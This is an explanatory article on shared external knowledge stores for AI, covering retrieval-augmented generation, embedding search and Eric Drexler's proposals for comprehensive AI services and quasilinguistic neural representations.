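# Shared external knowledge stores in proposals for AI services

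## How a language model uses knowledge stored outside it

An external knowledge store is a collection of recorded knowledge, kept outside an AI model, that the model uses while it runs. A store might hold one company's manuals or all of Wikipedia. Many systems can read the same store, and if its entries are ordinary text, people can read and correct them too. Models usually use such a store through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant items from the store and gives them to a model before the model answers. Some proposals for advanced AI go much further and would keep most of AI systems' knowledge in large shared stores. The fullest of these proposals are by the technology researcher Eric Drexler.

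### Weights, context and store

A language model takes in text and produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that its developers set by training the model on a very large body of text. Developers normally don't change the weights after training. The model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from the weights alone, such as the capital of France or how to conjugate a Spanish verb.

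The context is the text or vectors (lists of numbers) that the model receives as input for the current task, including the user's question, the conversation so far and any attached documents. A model can use a fact from its context that was not in its training data, but the next conversation starts without that fact.

An external store keeps its contents from one conversation to the next, as a model's weights do, but it sits outside the model. An entry in the store affects an answer only after software copies it into the context, and the model still relies on its weights to interpret the entry.

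If a shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, a model that learned "30 days" in training will probably keep giving the old figure until someone retrains it. The shop could instead paste the new policy into the context of every conversation, or it could correct one line in a shared knowledge store, so that every system that fetches the line gets the new figure.

*AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides a language model's memory in the same way and compares the strengths and drawbacks of each location. Weights contain nothing from after the end of training, and further training is expensive and can make a model lose earlier abilities (catastrophic forgetting). Contexts had grown to millions of tokens by the time of the survey, but long inputs take a lot of computation, and models tend to overlook material in the middle. A store is easy to update and can preserve provenance,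 the record of where an entry came from and what it was derived from. But searching a store takes time and may return irrelevant passages, and a large store needs a complicated index.

Storing knowledge in a model's weights has advantages, which is partly why the argument over shared stores has two sides. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists fast answers without a lookup, compact deployment and good performance across many tasks. The same review considers it a central limitation that knowledge in weights is hard to update selectively, combine and govern. A 30-day refund period, for example, isn't stored in the weights as a line of text that someone could correct. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, likewise describes knowledge in weights as often less transparent and harder to edit safely.

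### Searching by meaning

A large store holds far more text than fits in a model's context, so software has to choose which passages to copy into it. The obvious method is to search for passages that share words with the question, but this fails when the question and the passage use different words for the same thing. For example, if a customer asks about sending back a jumper, the search may miss a page headed "Refunds".

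Embeddings avoid this problem. An embedding is a vector that a trained neural network computes to represent the meaning of a word, passage or other item. Training pushes the vectors of texts with similar meanings to point in similar directions, in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector. Researchers call the high-dimensional space of a model's embeddings and internal vectors its latent space.

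To compare two embeddings, software usually takes the cosine of the angle between them. The idea is older than neural search. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, traces it to 1975, when Gerard Salton and colleagues turned each document into a vector of word weights and ranked documents by their cosine with the query. Today's systems get their vectors from neural networks and keep the formula:

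similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The top half is the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying each number in q by the number in the same position in d and adding up the results. The bottom half is the product of the two vectors' lengths, and dividing by it means that only direction affects the score. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

In a simple example, each embedding has only two numbers. The customer's question has the embedding (1, 0), and the shop's store holds three passages: the refund policy at (0.8, 0.6), a page on delivery times at (0.6, 0.8) and a history of the firm at (0, 1). All four vectors have length 1 (for the refund policy, 0.8² + 0.6² = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1), so each passage's score is just its dot product with the question.

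- Refund policy: 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8
- Delivery times: 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6
- History of the firm: 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0

A search for the best two passages returns the refund policy and the delivery page, in that order, and leaves the history out.

Real embeddings are much longer (one common OpenAI model produces 1,536 numbers per text), but the arithmetic is the same. OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* scores three sentences against the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 gets a cosine of 65% and a keyword score of zero. A sentence about eating a moon cake gets the highest keyword score of the three, 40%, and the lowest cosine, 28%.

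A high cosine means that two texts are about similar things, but it doesn't show whether the passage is true or current. The shop's old 30-day policy and its new 14-day policy would score almost the same against a question about refunds, so an outdated copy that someone forgot to delete may well rank first.

One vector per passage is also not enough for every search. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) showed that the number of dimensions in the vectors limits which combinations of documents any query can return as its top results. The best embedding models of the time failed the paper's test of this limit, even though its queries were very simple. Giving each document several vectors helps. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proved an exponential gap between the two designs in the rankings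 they can express. Keyword search is also still used, because it is often safer for names, product codes and other rare strings. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes combining keyword and embedding search as a robust default.

### From documents to a cited answer

RAG combines this kind of search with a language model in seven steps: split, embed, index, search, insert, generate and cite. The first three steps happen before anyone asks a question, and the other four happen each time someone asks one.

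Software first splits the documents into chunks, since a whole manual is too long to insert and too varied for one embedding. OpenAI's default is 800 tokens per chunk with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbours, while van Duijn and colleagues suggest 300 to 500 tokens with an overlap of 10–15%. Chunks overlap because a fixed cut can separate related text. Without overlap, if "refunds within 14 days" ends one chunk and "except on sale items" begins the next, a search may return the rule without its exception.

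An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, which the system stores with the text and usually the file name and date. The index arranges the vectors so that a search doesn't have to compare the question with every one. Large stores use approximate search methods, which are much faster but occasionally miss a close match.

The system may reword a question before searching. OpenAI's tool, for example, can shorten a long request about the height of the main office building to "primary office building height". The system then embeds the result and collects the chunks with the highest scores. Often a slower but more accurate model re-ranks these chunks. Van Duijn and colleagues recommend re-ranking about a hundred and giving the language model six to twelve.

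Insertion is the simplest step. Software copies the chosen chunks into the context beside the question, without changing the model. Tang and colleagues also describe systems that feed in passages as compressed vectors or merge them into the weights, but copying text is the default. The model then generates its answer from both the context and what its weights contain. The prompt can instruct the model to rely only on the passages, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees that it will.

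Anthropic's *Citations* documents one working design for citation. Software splits the supplied documents into sentences, the model outputs markers pointing to particular sentences as it writes, and software replaces those markers with quoted text and its location. The quotation therefore comes from the document itself, but the model can still point to the wrong sentence.

How much of this can a person check or change? It varies a good deal from step to step.

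| Step | What a person can inspect | What a person can change | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | The documents and the chunks | The text itself, chunk size, overlap | Little |
| Embed | Only rows of numbers | The choice of embedding model | Why a chunk got the vector it did |
| Index | The list of entries, with files and dates | Entries, by adding, replacing or deleting them | Little |
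| Search | The reworded query, the chunks returned, their scores | Filters, score threshold, number of results | Why one chunk outscored another |
| Insert | The exact text that enters the context | The selection and order of chunks | Little |
| Generate | The finished answer | The instructions, the choice of model | How passages and weights combined to give the answer |
| Cite | The quoted passage and its location | Whether the system asks for citations | Whether the answer really came from that passage |

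The table assumes someone who runs the whole system, and users see less than that. For example, when Anthropic's web search returns a response, it lists each query and the address and title of each page, but the page content that the model received is encrypted, and each citation includes at most 150 readable characters. Changes can also be delayed. OpenAI warns that text from a deleted file may keep appearing in search results for a short time.

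Text can sometimes be recovered from its embedding, but not reliably enough to be a good way of inspecting a store. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained a model to reconstruct texts of 60 to 80 characters from their embeddings alone. For one OpenAI embedding model, it recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of instructions on health topics exactly, ignoring capitals and stray spaces. Leaked vectors are therefore a privacy risk. However, most of the texts were not recovered exactly, and a normal chunk is many times longer. This limitation would matter in a store that held only vectors, but it hardly matters in ordinary RAG, which keeps the readable text alongside each vector.

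### Where RAG came from and how developers use it now

Researchers had attached external memories to neural networks for some years before Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. The team, mostly at Facebook AI Research, split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word chunks and connected it to BART, a language model with 400 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. They called the weights "parametric memory" and the Wikipedia index "non-parametric memory".

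One version of their system worked out the probability of an answer y to a question x by adding up over the retrieved passages z:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Here p(z | x) is the weight the search gives to a passage, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that the language model produces the answer given the question and that passage. The weight rises with the dot product of the question's and passage's embeddings, so passages that match the question better count for more. Training adjusted the language model and the part that embeds questions, but left the passage embeddings fixed.

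The experiment most relevant to shared stores tested the effect of replacing the store. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 positions held by world leaders where the holder had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the same system questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?", first with a 2016 index and then with a 2018 one. With the index that matched the date, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the wrong index, it named 12% and 4%. Replacing the store therefore changed the answers without retraining. The questions were about as easy as such questions get, with one fact each in a fixed wording, but the system still missed about three in ten with the right index. On a standard set of search questions, when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the system still answered 11.8% correctly, whether from its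 weights or from clues in the text.

Lewis and colleagues also noted that their memory was "human-readable" and "human-writable" because it was raw text. Some related systems of the time retrieved learned vectors, which have neither property.

By 2026, developers usually leave a language model's weights unchanged and connect the model to an external store or the whole web. Many models now choose their own searches. Anthropic's *Web search tool* lets Claude decide whether to search and when to search again, typically one to three times for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison. Mistral's *Agentic Search* lets a model open a source, read the neighbouring chunks and look for exact words. Much use of language models still involves no search. According to MediaPost's *Search Fills the Gaps for AI Chat*, the share of ChatGPT sessions with search switched on ranged from 15% to 66.3% in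 data to February 2026 from the marketing-data firm Semrush.

In nearly all of these products, the store supplements a model that already has broad knowledge in its weights. Drexler's *LLMs and Beyond* (2025) treats RAG as a first step, calls chunks of text a crude way to represent knowledge, and proposes stores of embeddings with links to their sources, so that models could be smaller and hold much less knowledge themselves. This continues a line of thought from his 2019 model of comprehensive AI services, in which general capability comes from many task-focused systems instead of one agent. The rival view is that knowledge is more useful inside a general model than in a store that many systems share, because inside the model it can combine freely with everything else the model has learned.

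## Comprehensive AI services: separating knowledge from the systems that use it

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of how AI could become able to do almost any task without any single system being able to do them all. Drexler (2019) set it out at book length in *Reframing Superintelligence*, written for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. Drexler started from what AI developers already do, whereas many earlier writers on AI risk had pictured artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single agent that pursues goals in the world and rewrites itself to become more capable.

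*The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), his slides for a workshop that January, reduces the argument to a few steps. AI systems come out of research and development, and they provide services by performing tasks. Research and development also consists of tasks, such as designing and testing networks, so AI can take over more and more of it. AI technology then improves faster, and developers can produce a service for nearly any task that people want done, including developing new services. On this view, "general" intelligence is the ability to keep producing new services, and no single system needs all the skills.

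In a glossary entry on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, Sotala (2020) defines a service as an AI system that delivers limited results on a task using limited resources in limited time. Services can call on other services. For example, a self-driving car that talks to its passengers would combine separate components for vision, planning, speech recognition and interpretation, and developers could test each one separately and reuse it elsewhere. The car is an agent, and CAIS allows many such agents, but they are products with particular jobs.

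Drexler offers the model partly as a description of current practice and partly as advice, because he thinks it is a safer way to build powerful AI. He doesn't claim it removes the danger, since people could use the services to do harm or to build a dangerous agent, and a group of connected services might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that the abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed very differently from anything he had expected.

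CAIS does not include a shared store of text or data that all services would read, a format for its entries or a procedure for correcting them. But Drexler makes several claims about which knowledge an AI system needs to contain and which it could get from outside. These claims are premises in the case for a shared store, and each can be right or wrong independently of the others.

### Learning, competence and knowledge

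Drexler argues that discussions of superintelligence often confuse the ability to learn with the ability to solve problems now. We use "intelligent" for both a child who learns quickly and an expert who can solve hard problems. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories, he could still solve hard problems. In AI, the two abilities are routinely separated, because developers normally don't change a model's weights after training.

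A system that doesn't learn while it works can begin every task in the same state, and any lasting record stays somewhere people control. Drexler values this mainly because a fixed system is easier to test and predict than one that changes with use.

However, a system that has stopped learning can still contain a great deal of knowledge, as a language model with fixed weights does. Moving the knowledge outside the system as well requires a different argument, and Drexler had made an early version of it four years before.

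### Learners with almost no knowledge of the world

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, imagined a difficult situation in which researchers have AI that can build better AI, can't see how it works inside, and don't yet know how to control a superintelligent agent. MDL stands for minimum description length, roughly the size of the shortest set of instructions from which someone could build a system. He wrote the process of improvement as an operation:

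Improve(base AI, object AI, metric) → new AI

The base AI rewrites the object AI to score better on the metric. If the metric rewards performance, the result is a smarter system. Drexler proposed rewarding small size instead, provided that the new system could still learn a wide range of tasks when taught. Anything the system could easily learn later then lowers its score by adding size, so repeated improvement should remove it.

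Vocabulary would be among the first things removed. Infants show that a learner doesn't need to start with any words, and reasoning from logic or physics couldn't produce a dictionary of Chinese or Chicomuceltec (a Mayan language). The same applies to history and most of biology. The remaining knowledge would mainly be in subjects like mathematics, logic and computer science. Developers would then teach each copy of the learner one speciality. They would control the information it received, which Drexler calls knowledge metering, and could return the system to a saved state after each task so that it didn't accumulate more knowledge.

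Drexler took up the idea again in 2019 under the name "learning kernels". Systems would compete to produce the kernel with the lowest weighted total of two costs, which we can write as:

cost = a × description length + b × resources used in expansion

Expansion turns the kernel into working systems by giving it computing power, training data and other components. The weight a is large, and b is just large enough to rule out kernels that would take an absurd amount of resources to expand. A kernel counts as general if its expanded systems perform well on a varied set of demonstration tasks, such as translation, theorem proving and spacecraft design. Suppose two kernels both count as general and differ only in that one includes a list of the world's cities. The list makes that kernel longer, so the other is preferred, and training can later supply the cities to any system that needs them.

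This was a thought experiment about AI far more capable than any that existed, and Drexler presented it as one possible way out of a bad situation. It also doesn't include an external store. A kernel gets its knowledge through training, so the knowledge ends up in the weights of the specialist systems that develop from it. The 2015 report lists "Teaching v. database-loading" among its topics for further study, but doesn't pursue the choice.

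In an appendix to that report, Drexler sketches an engineering system in which some components generate designs, others evaluate them in simulation, and a curator saves the new and successful ones in an indexed catalogue. The generators can look up earlier solutions there, so the system gets better at engineering over time even if every component returns to its starting state after each task. The catalogue is an external store that several AI components share, though it holds only engineering designs.

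### Controlling what a system can read

Neural networks are hard to interpret, and Drexler thinks it would be unwise to count on that changing. He therefore looks for ways to control a system from outside. If a system never receives a piece of information, in training or in use, that information will also be missing from its internal state and outputs. This also holds for groups of systems, because a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, whatever code the components use to communicate.

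Drexler makes the argument in words, but information theory has a standard result of the same form, the data processing inequality. Let X be the information that someone wants to keep out, Y everything that the system receives, and Z its output. Then:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, which measures how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. The output can't contain more information about X than the inputs did, however intelligent the system is.

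The inequality also shows a weakness in the argument, because I(X; Y) includes every indirect clue and so can be large even if no document states X. Drexler's example is an easy case because nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. But if a developer removed every description of how to make a certain poison and left in the chemistry textbooks, a good enough chemist or AI system might be able to reconstruct the method. Drexler accepts that inference blurs the limits of what a system contains. He had been more cautious in 2015, when he wrote that for informal knowledge of the world the extent of possible inference "may be extraordinarily hard to judge".

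Researchers can partially check whether a network's internal vectors contain a given kind of information by training a second network to extract it. If the second network succeeds, the information is there, and if it fails, the information is probably absent, unless the first network encodes it in a way the second can't extract.

The operator of a system with an external store can control both the training data and the entries that the system may read. Access to entries is much easier to change. An operator could let a medical service read entries on drug doses and block a travel service from the same entries, without retraining either. But blocking an entry limits what a service knows only to the extent that its model didn't learn the same information in training, and a model trained on much of the public web has learned a great deal of it.

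### Will a system leave out what it can get elsewhere?

Drexler argues that, under the right training pressures, a system with access to an efficient external resource will not develop the same capability internally. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its designers removed everything that didn't make it faster. Similarly, if training penalises a network for its size or the computation it uses, the network should not use capacity to duplicate something it can call on.

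This depends on three conditions. The system must have the resource while it trains, the resource must take little effort to use, and training must penalize the use of internal capacity. Ordinary RAG generally fails to meet the first condition, since developers usually attach the store after training, when the model has already learned its facts without it.

The resource argument also doesn't apply equally to all knowledge. Suppose keeping a fact in the weights uses s units of resources, each lookup uses c, and the system needs the fact n times. Storing the fact externally uses fewer resources only if n × c is less than s. A translation system needs the meaning of "water" constantly and the melting point of gallium almost never, so even strong pressure to reduce the model's size would push out the melting point long before the meaning of "water".

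Drexler's examples of outside resources are vision systems and physical models, which are closer to skills than to collections of facts. He cites no experiment for the claim. It is a reasonable prediction about stores of facts, but testing it requires training models with and without a store.

If the prediction holds, people gain a way to see what a system is doing. When a capability exists only in an outside resource, a system has to call that resource to use it, and software can record the call. Drexler describes this as a kind of "mind reading". A system that organises food production would normally call services for preparing and delivering food. If it also called services for synthesising neurotoxins that could go into food, the pattern might trigger a warning, even if nobody could interpret the system's internal vectors.

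A shared store could keep a similar record of which entries each system reads. This would be most useful for knowledge that is absent from the model's weights, since the log would not record facts the model recalls without looking them up. The log would also show the subject of the work more clearly than its purpose, since a hospital's poisons unit would look up many of the same entries as a poisoner.

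### Pooled experience and fast lookup

Drexler argues that pooling the experience of many agents and training centrally is far more efficient than having each agent learn from its own experience, as people do. Discussions of AI often assume individual learning. He uses self-driving cars as the example. If a thousand cars each drive 50 miles a day, the developer collects 50,000 miles of experience daily, which would take one car a thousand days. With N agents, gathering a given amount of experience takes 1/N as long as with one, and each agent's share of the training cost also falls to 1/N. If the developer quickly fixes every new kind of error, the chance that a particular car will encounter a given error is at most about 1/N.

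This is a strong argument for sharing knowledge, but it doesn't favour a readable store over weights. In Drexler's account, the pooled experience goes into a new version of the software, which every car downloads. A wrong lesson about icy bridges would be as hard to correct as an outdated refund period in a language model's weights. A store might not solve the problem, because much of what a driver learns is a skill, such as how hard to brake, and may not fit into entries.

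Drexler discusses external memory only briefly, in a survey of ways to combine neural networks with conventional software. He notes that networks have limited room for information, which becomes a serious problem when they must represent "an indefinitely large body of information". Conventional software can give a network an external memory for storing and retrieving items. By 2019, the size of such a store was not a strong objection to it, because search was already fast. An algorithm published in 2017 could find 100 near neighbours among more than 10 million embeddings in milliseconds on a single processor, and the retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products on a scale of billions of items and customers.

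Drexler proposed this kind of search mainly for finding services. He would train embeddings of tasks and services together, so that a task's embedding is close to those of the services that can perform it. Suppose a delivery robot needs to find pedestrians in dark video, quickly and on a small processor. Software would turn that request into a vector and compare it with the stored vectors of thousands of trained networks, usually by the cosine measure that RAG uses for passages. The closest match might be a small network for detecting people in street scenes at night. If no network is close enough, the request goes to a slower and more expensive service that can train a new one for the job.

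Drexler pictures services as tiles that cover a space of possible tasks, with broad services as large tiles and missing services as gaps. Searching for a service returns a working system, while RAG returns a piece of text, but the mechanism is nearly the same. His list of existing applications includes matching images to recipes, news stories to readers, and questions to factual statements. Matching questions to factual statements is very close to looking up facts in a store, though he doesn't suggest that all services should share one store.

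### A translation service with little knowledge or a lot

Translation shows how these ideas work together and where they conflict. In a German chemistry textbook, the word *Fällung* means precipitation, the formation of a solid in a solution. In a forestry manual, it means cutting down trees. A translator who knows no chemistry could easily translate the *Fällung* of silver chloride as "felling".

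One way to make a translation service safe is to restrict its knowledge. Its developer could leave chemistry out of the training data and block access to chemical references. If the exclusion were thorough, the service couldn't reveal how to make a nerve agent, because it wouldn't contain the information. But it would also be bad at translating chemistry textbooks, and similar exclusions would make it bad at translating medical records, news reports and crime novels.

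Drexler instead recommends letting a translation system learn as much as possible and limiting what it does, because good translation requires an understanding of history, engineering, human motives and much else. In a 2018 talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described a system that has complete knowledge of the world and uses it only to turn one string of characters into another. It receives a text, returns a translation and finishes. Training rewards good translations that use little computation, so a system that used computation for plans of its own would do worse than one that didn't.

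Drexler was partly describing existing technology. Google had trained its translation system on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and one version handled 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters, the same number as the version for a single pair. Sentences with the same meaning in different languages produced similar internal vectors. Drexler took this as evidence that the system represented meaning largely independently of language.

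The two approaches are consistent, and Drexler names them as distinct ways to restrict what a system can do. Restricting a system's inputs limits the information it could use or reveal, while training it for a narrow task limits what it does with the information it has. A chip-design service could have both restrictions, since it needs no knowledge of politics. A general translator has to rely on the limits of its task, because almost any knowledge could help with some text, so there is no assurance that it lacks dangerous information.

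Drexler expects efficient training to let specialised parts of a translator share knowledge freely. For example, a part that handles the history of chemistry would benefit from knowledge of both chemistry and history. This sharing improves the translations but makes it hard to tell what knowledge any one part lacks.

Having a translator only turn text into text does not limit it much, because a chatbot does the same and its output can be a translation, a computer program or a plan for a robbery. The limit has to come from how developers train the translator and what they let it do. Drexler says it is an open question how many tasks could safely combine broad knowledge with a narrow job in this way, and he warns that the same breadth of understanding would be very dangerous in an autonomous company that pursued profit without constraint. The general-purpose language models that came after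 his report make the question harder, because developers now often start with one broadly trained model and use it for many different tasks.

An external store would allow a compromise that Drexler didn't describe in 2019, in which the translator has broad knowledge available but receives only a small part of it for each job. The translator could keep grammar, common words and a sense of style in its weights, and look up specialised knowledge when a text required it. For the chemistry textbook, it would read entries on precipitation and silver chloride, and the store would record that it had read them. For a crime novel, the operator could block entries on making poisons and leave the rest open.

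This would work only if developers could keep the specialised knowledge out of the weights without making the translations worse, and if the translator could detect when it needed to look something up. A system that wasn't trained on the chemical sense of *Fällung* ("precipitation") may translate it as "felling" in a sentence about silver chloride, without detecting a problem or searching for another meaning. Drexler's later proposals, beginning in 2021 with quasilinguistic neural representations (graphs whose nodes and links carry embeddings), do include large stores that many systems would share.

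## Drexler's machine-readable corpora: from quasilinguistic representations to Large Knowledge Models

Drexler's 2019 report on comprehensive AI services left out a shared knowledge store, but he proposed one two years later. His 175-page report *QNRs* (2021) describes a language for machines and large collections of text in that language, which many AI systems would read and add to. In 2025 he proposed a simpler design, the Large Knowledge Model (LKM). Neither was a working system, so the case for them depends on arguments and on how well their separate parts already work.

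### Machines that write things worth keeping

Human knowledge accumulates because people write it down. A chemistry student doesn't have to rediscover the elements, and may add a result that later students will read. Drexler (2021), in *Language for Intelligent Machines*, a short summary of the report, argues that AI systems need the same ability. He calls a machine fully literate if it can read, assess what it reads, and write contributions to shared knowledge that are worth keeping. The language models of 2021 had learned from vast amounts of text and wrote fluently, but their writing was too unreliable to add to an encyclopaedia.

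The blogger Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the report in *QNR prospects* (2022), pointed out a related waste in how each new version of a model like OpenAI's GPT-3 relearned the basics from scratch. If earlier systems had left good records, a new one could start from them.

Drexler thought English and other human languages were a poor medium for these records. Neural networks learn through many tiny changes to numbers, each of which slightly reduces the error. This works with vectors but not with words, because there is no word 1% of the way from "warm" to "hot". Because a sentence is a string of words, every reader also has to work out again which words belong together and what each "it" refers to. Some things are also hard to put into words. Software can draw a particular face from about a hundred numbers, but not from a page of description.

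### One claim as text and as a graph

Drexler's alternative is the quasilinguistic neural representation (QNR), a graph whose nodes and links carry embeddings. "Quasilinguistic" means language-like. The vectors do the work of words, and the links do the work of grammar. In symbols, a QNR has at least four parts:

QNR = (V, E, f, g)

V is the set of nodes, E is the set of links between them, f gives each node a vector, and g gives each link a vector.

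Take the sentence "Judging by two small trials, drug A probably lowers blood pressure in older adults." A QNR for it could have one node for the claim as a whole, with links to four other nodes:

- claim → *cause* → drug A
- claim → *effect* → lower blood pressure
- claim → *group* → older adults
- claim → *evidence* → two small trials

The words in this list are labels for human readers. In the QNR, each of the five nodes and four links would carry a vector instead. The claim node's vector could encode the moderate confidence that "probably" expresses in the sentence.

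The English sentence could mean that the writer doubts the drug works at all, or that the writer is sure it works in younger people and doubts only that it works in older ones. The graph can separate these meanings by putting the doubt in the vector of either the claim node or the *group* link. After a third trial, a system could also raise the confidence slightly without having to choose between "probably" and "very probably".

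| | Text | QNR |
|---|---|---|
| What "probably" applies to | The reader has to judge | The doubt belongs to a particular node or link |
| How strong "probably" is | One word covers a wide range | The vector can take any value in the range |
| What the entry contains about drug A | Its name | A vector that could also reflect its chemistry and uses |
| The writer's exact words | All there | Missing, unless the store keeps the text as well |
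| Whether a person can read it | Yes | Only after software translates it |

Drexler argues that QNRs are strictly more expressive than human language because a vector can stand for any word and for many things that have no word. Similarly, a directed graph can represent the syntax of any sentence and many structures that no sentence has. This shows that QNRs could express more, but not that AI systems would learn to use them well. For example, two systems might write the same claim about drug A as two different graphs, and a third system would have to discover that they match. Drexler treats better performance in practice as a separate, stronger claim that needs a longer argument.

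Some readers couldn't work out what a QNR is. One asked Drexler for a brief mathematical definition, doubting that he had defined a syntax over embeddings that generalises both formal logic and human language. The four-part definition above doesn't settle this, because it describes any graph with vectors attached, such as a map of protein interactions in a yeast cell. It has no equivalent of English grammar or the formal rules of logic to specify which graphs are well formed and how the meaning of a whole graph follows from the meanings of its parts.

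Drexler expects training to supply the missing rules, so no one would write them down. He also draws no sharp line between QNRs and the vectors and graphs that researchers already use, which he considers a strength because it makes the idea more realistic. This overlap does make progress more plausible, but it also makes the proposal hard to test, because almost any successful system that combined graphs with vectors could count as confirmation.

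### Translating text into QNRs and back

A store of quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs) would need a lot of content, and most recorded knowledge is in ordinary text. Drexler therefore proposes to train networks that translate between text and QNRs. An encoder turns a sentence into a graph, and a decoder produces text from the graph alone. In the simplest version, the decoder must reproduce the original sentence, and training adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between the original and the output. If the encoder leaves out a detail, such as a mention of two small trials, the decoder can't restore it, and the error rises.

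The target can also be the same sentence in another language. A graph that recorded only the order of the English words would not help much with a Japanese translation, so this task rewards the encoder for representing meaning. Drexler would train on several tasks at once, including one in which software hides part of a graph and a network has to predict it from the rest. Researchers had long trained language models to fill in missing words, and this task does the same with ideas. If the hidden node is *group*, the network has to infer from the drug, the effect and the trials what kind of patient the claim is about.

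A successful round trip shows that the graph contains the information, but not that the information is where a person would look for it. An encoder could put the whole sentence into one node's vector and leave the other nodes nearly empty, and the decoder could still reconstruct the sentence. Developers would have to penalise such shortcuts or build networks that make them difficult.

The amount of text is not a serious obstacle. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion words, while Google's translation service was processing more than 30 trillion words a year in 2021. Translating GPT-3's training text once would be about 1% of that service's yearly work, although producing a graph might well take more computation per word than translating into French.

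### Comparing and merging entries

A large store would contain many overlapping entries. One might record that drug A, taken daily, lowers blood pressure in older adults, and another that drug A lowers blood pressure by about 5 points in people over 65. A literate machine should recognise that these entries describe the same effect and work out what follows from both.

In symbolic logic, the standard tool for this is unification, which compares two expressions part by part and fills the blanks in each with values from the other. It fails if the two expressions have different values in the same place. "Older adults" and "people over 65" are different strings, so strict unification would not merge the two entries. Soft unification instead treats two values as compatible if their vectors are close enough.

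| | Drug | Dose | Group | Fall in blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | A | daily | older adults | not given |
| Second entry | A | not given | people over 65 | about 5 points |
| What both entries support | A | not given | older adults | not given |
| Everything in either entry | A | daily | people over 65 | about 5 points |

The last two rows show why Drexler writes of a lattice. A lattice orders items so that any two have exactly one nearest item above both and exactly one nearest item below both. If we order statements from general at the top to specific at the bottom, the third row of the table is the nearest statement above the two entries (their join, a ∨ b), and the fourth is the nearest one below (their meet, a ∧ b). Drexler calls the lattice soft because vectors match only approximately.

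Vectors don't follow the rules of a lattice automatically, so Drexler suggests training networks with an added penalty for breaking them. We can write the quantity that training reduces as:

total error = task error + λ × lattice error

λ sets how much weight the lattice rules get. One rule is that merging an entry with itself should leave it unchanged (a ∧ a = a), and another is that merging two entries in either order should give the same result (a ∧ b = b ∧ a). A network that breaks these rules has a higher lattice error.

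Cingillioglu and Russo had already built soft unification into a neural network on a much smaller scale in *Learning Invariants through Soft Unification*. Their network was designed to use examples to learn general patterns such as "if someone went somewhere then they are there", where "someone" is a variable that can match Mary, John or anyone else. Such patterns are far simpler than the contents of a medical library, where sources disagree and use terms in different ways.

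Merging also risks creating claims that no source made. The last row of the table gives a fall of 5 points from a daily dose, which neither source reported, and the second trial may have used two doses a day. A careful system would store the merged entry as a guess and keep both originals. It would also check whether the two entries came from the same trial, to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Closeness between vectors is an imperfect guide, because "raises blood pressure" and "lowers blood pressure" appear in similar sentences and can have similar embeddings.

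### Writing back and looking things up

After comparing the entries, the system would write its conclusions into the store, where other systems could read them. Drexler thought this would help with two weaknesses of AI systems at the time. Some of their information was wrong, and a system that compared overlapping entries could mark or correct it. Other information was latent, meaning it could be inferred from several sources together but appeared in none of them.

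Systems would find entries by similarity, as RAG finds passages. The search vectors could be short, since Alibaba's product recommendations needed only 160 numbers per item. Similarity search finds entries on the same subject well, but Drexler noted in 2022 that it handles the connections inside an entry badly. It could find everything near "blood pressure" without showing which drug affected whose blood pressure. A system would therefore find a node by similarity and then follow its links.

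Graphs full of vectors could take up a lot of space. A vector of 1,536 four-byte numbers needs 6,144 bytes. Drexler suggests a fixed vocabulary of standard vectors, so that the store only has to keep the index of the nearest one. With 65,536 vectors in the vocabulary, each index fits into two bytes. But this rounds every meaning to the nearest vector in the vocabulary, which is much the same defect that Drexler finds in words. The vocabulary would have to be large enough for the rounding not to matter, or a system could combine several vectors from it.

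Drexler thinks a system should keep the skills and common sense it uses constantly in its weights, and keep detailed knowledge in the external store. For example, researchers had found that a language model could recite the first 824 digits of pi, and Drexler thought it implausible that training a trillion-parameter model was the best way to record the 824th.

### Keeping vectors comparable over time

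A shared store works only if every system that uses it interprets its vectors the same way. One reader noticed that Drexler's 2021 and 2022 texts did not mention drift, although word meanings change as knowledge grows, and the patterns of brain activity that represent things in mice also change.

In a store of vectors, drift could cause outright errors. Suppose an encoder represents "blood pressure" as (1, 0) and "heart rate" as (0, 1), and software fills the store with its output. Developers later retrain the encoder, and the new version swaps the two vectors. A search for "blood pressure" now uses (0, 1) and returns the old entries on heart rate, with a perfect similarity score of 1. Ordinary text doesn't have this problem, because retraining a model doesn't alter the words in a document.

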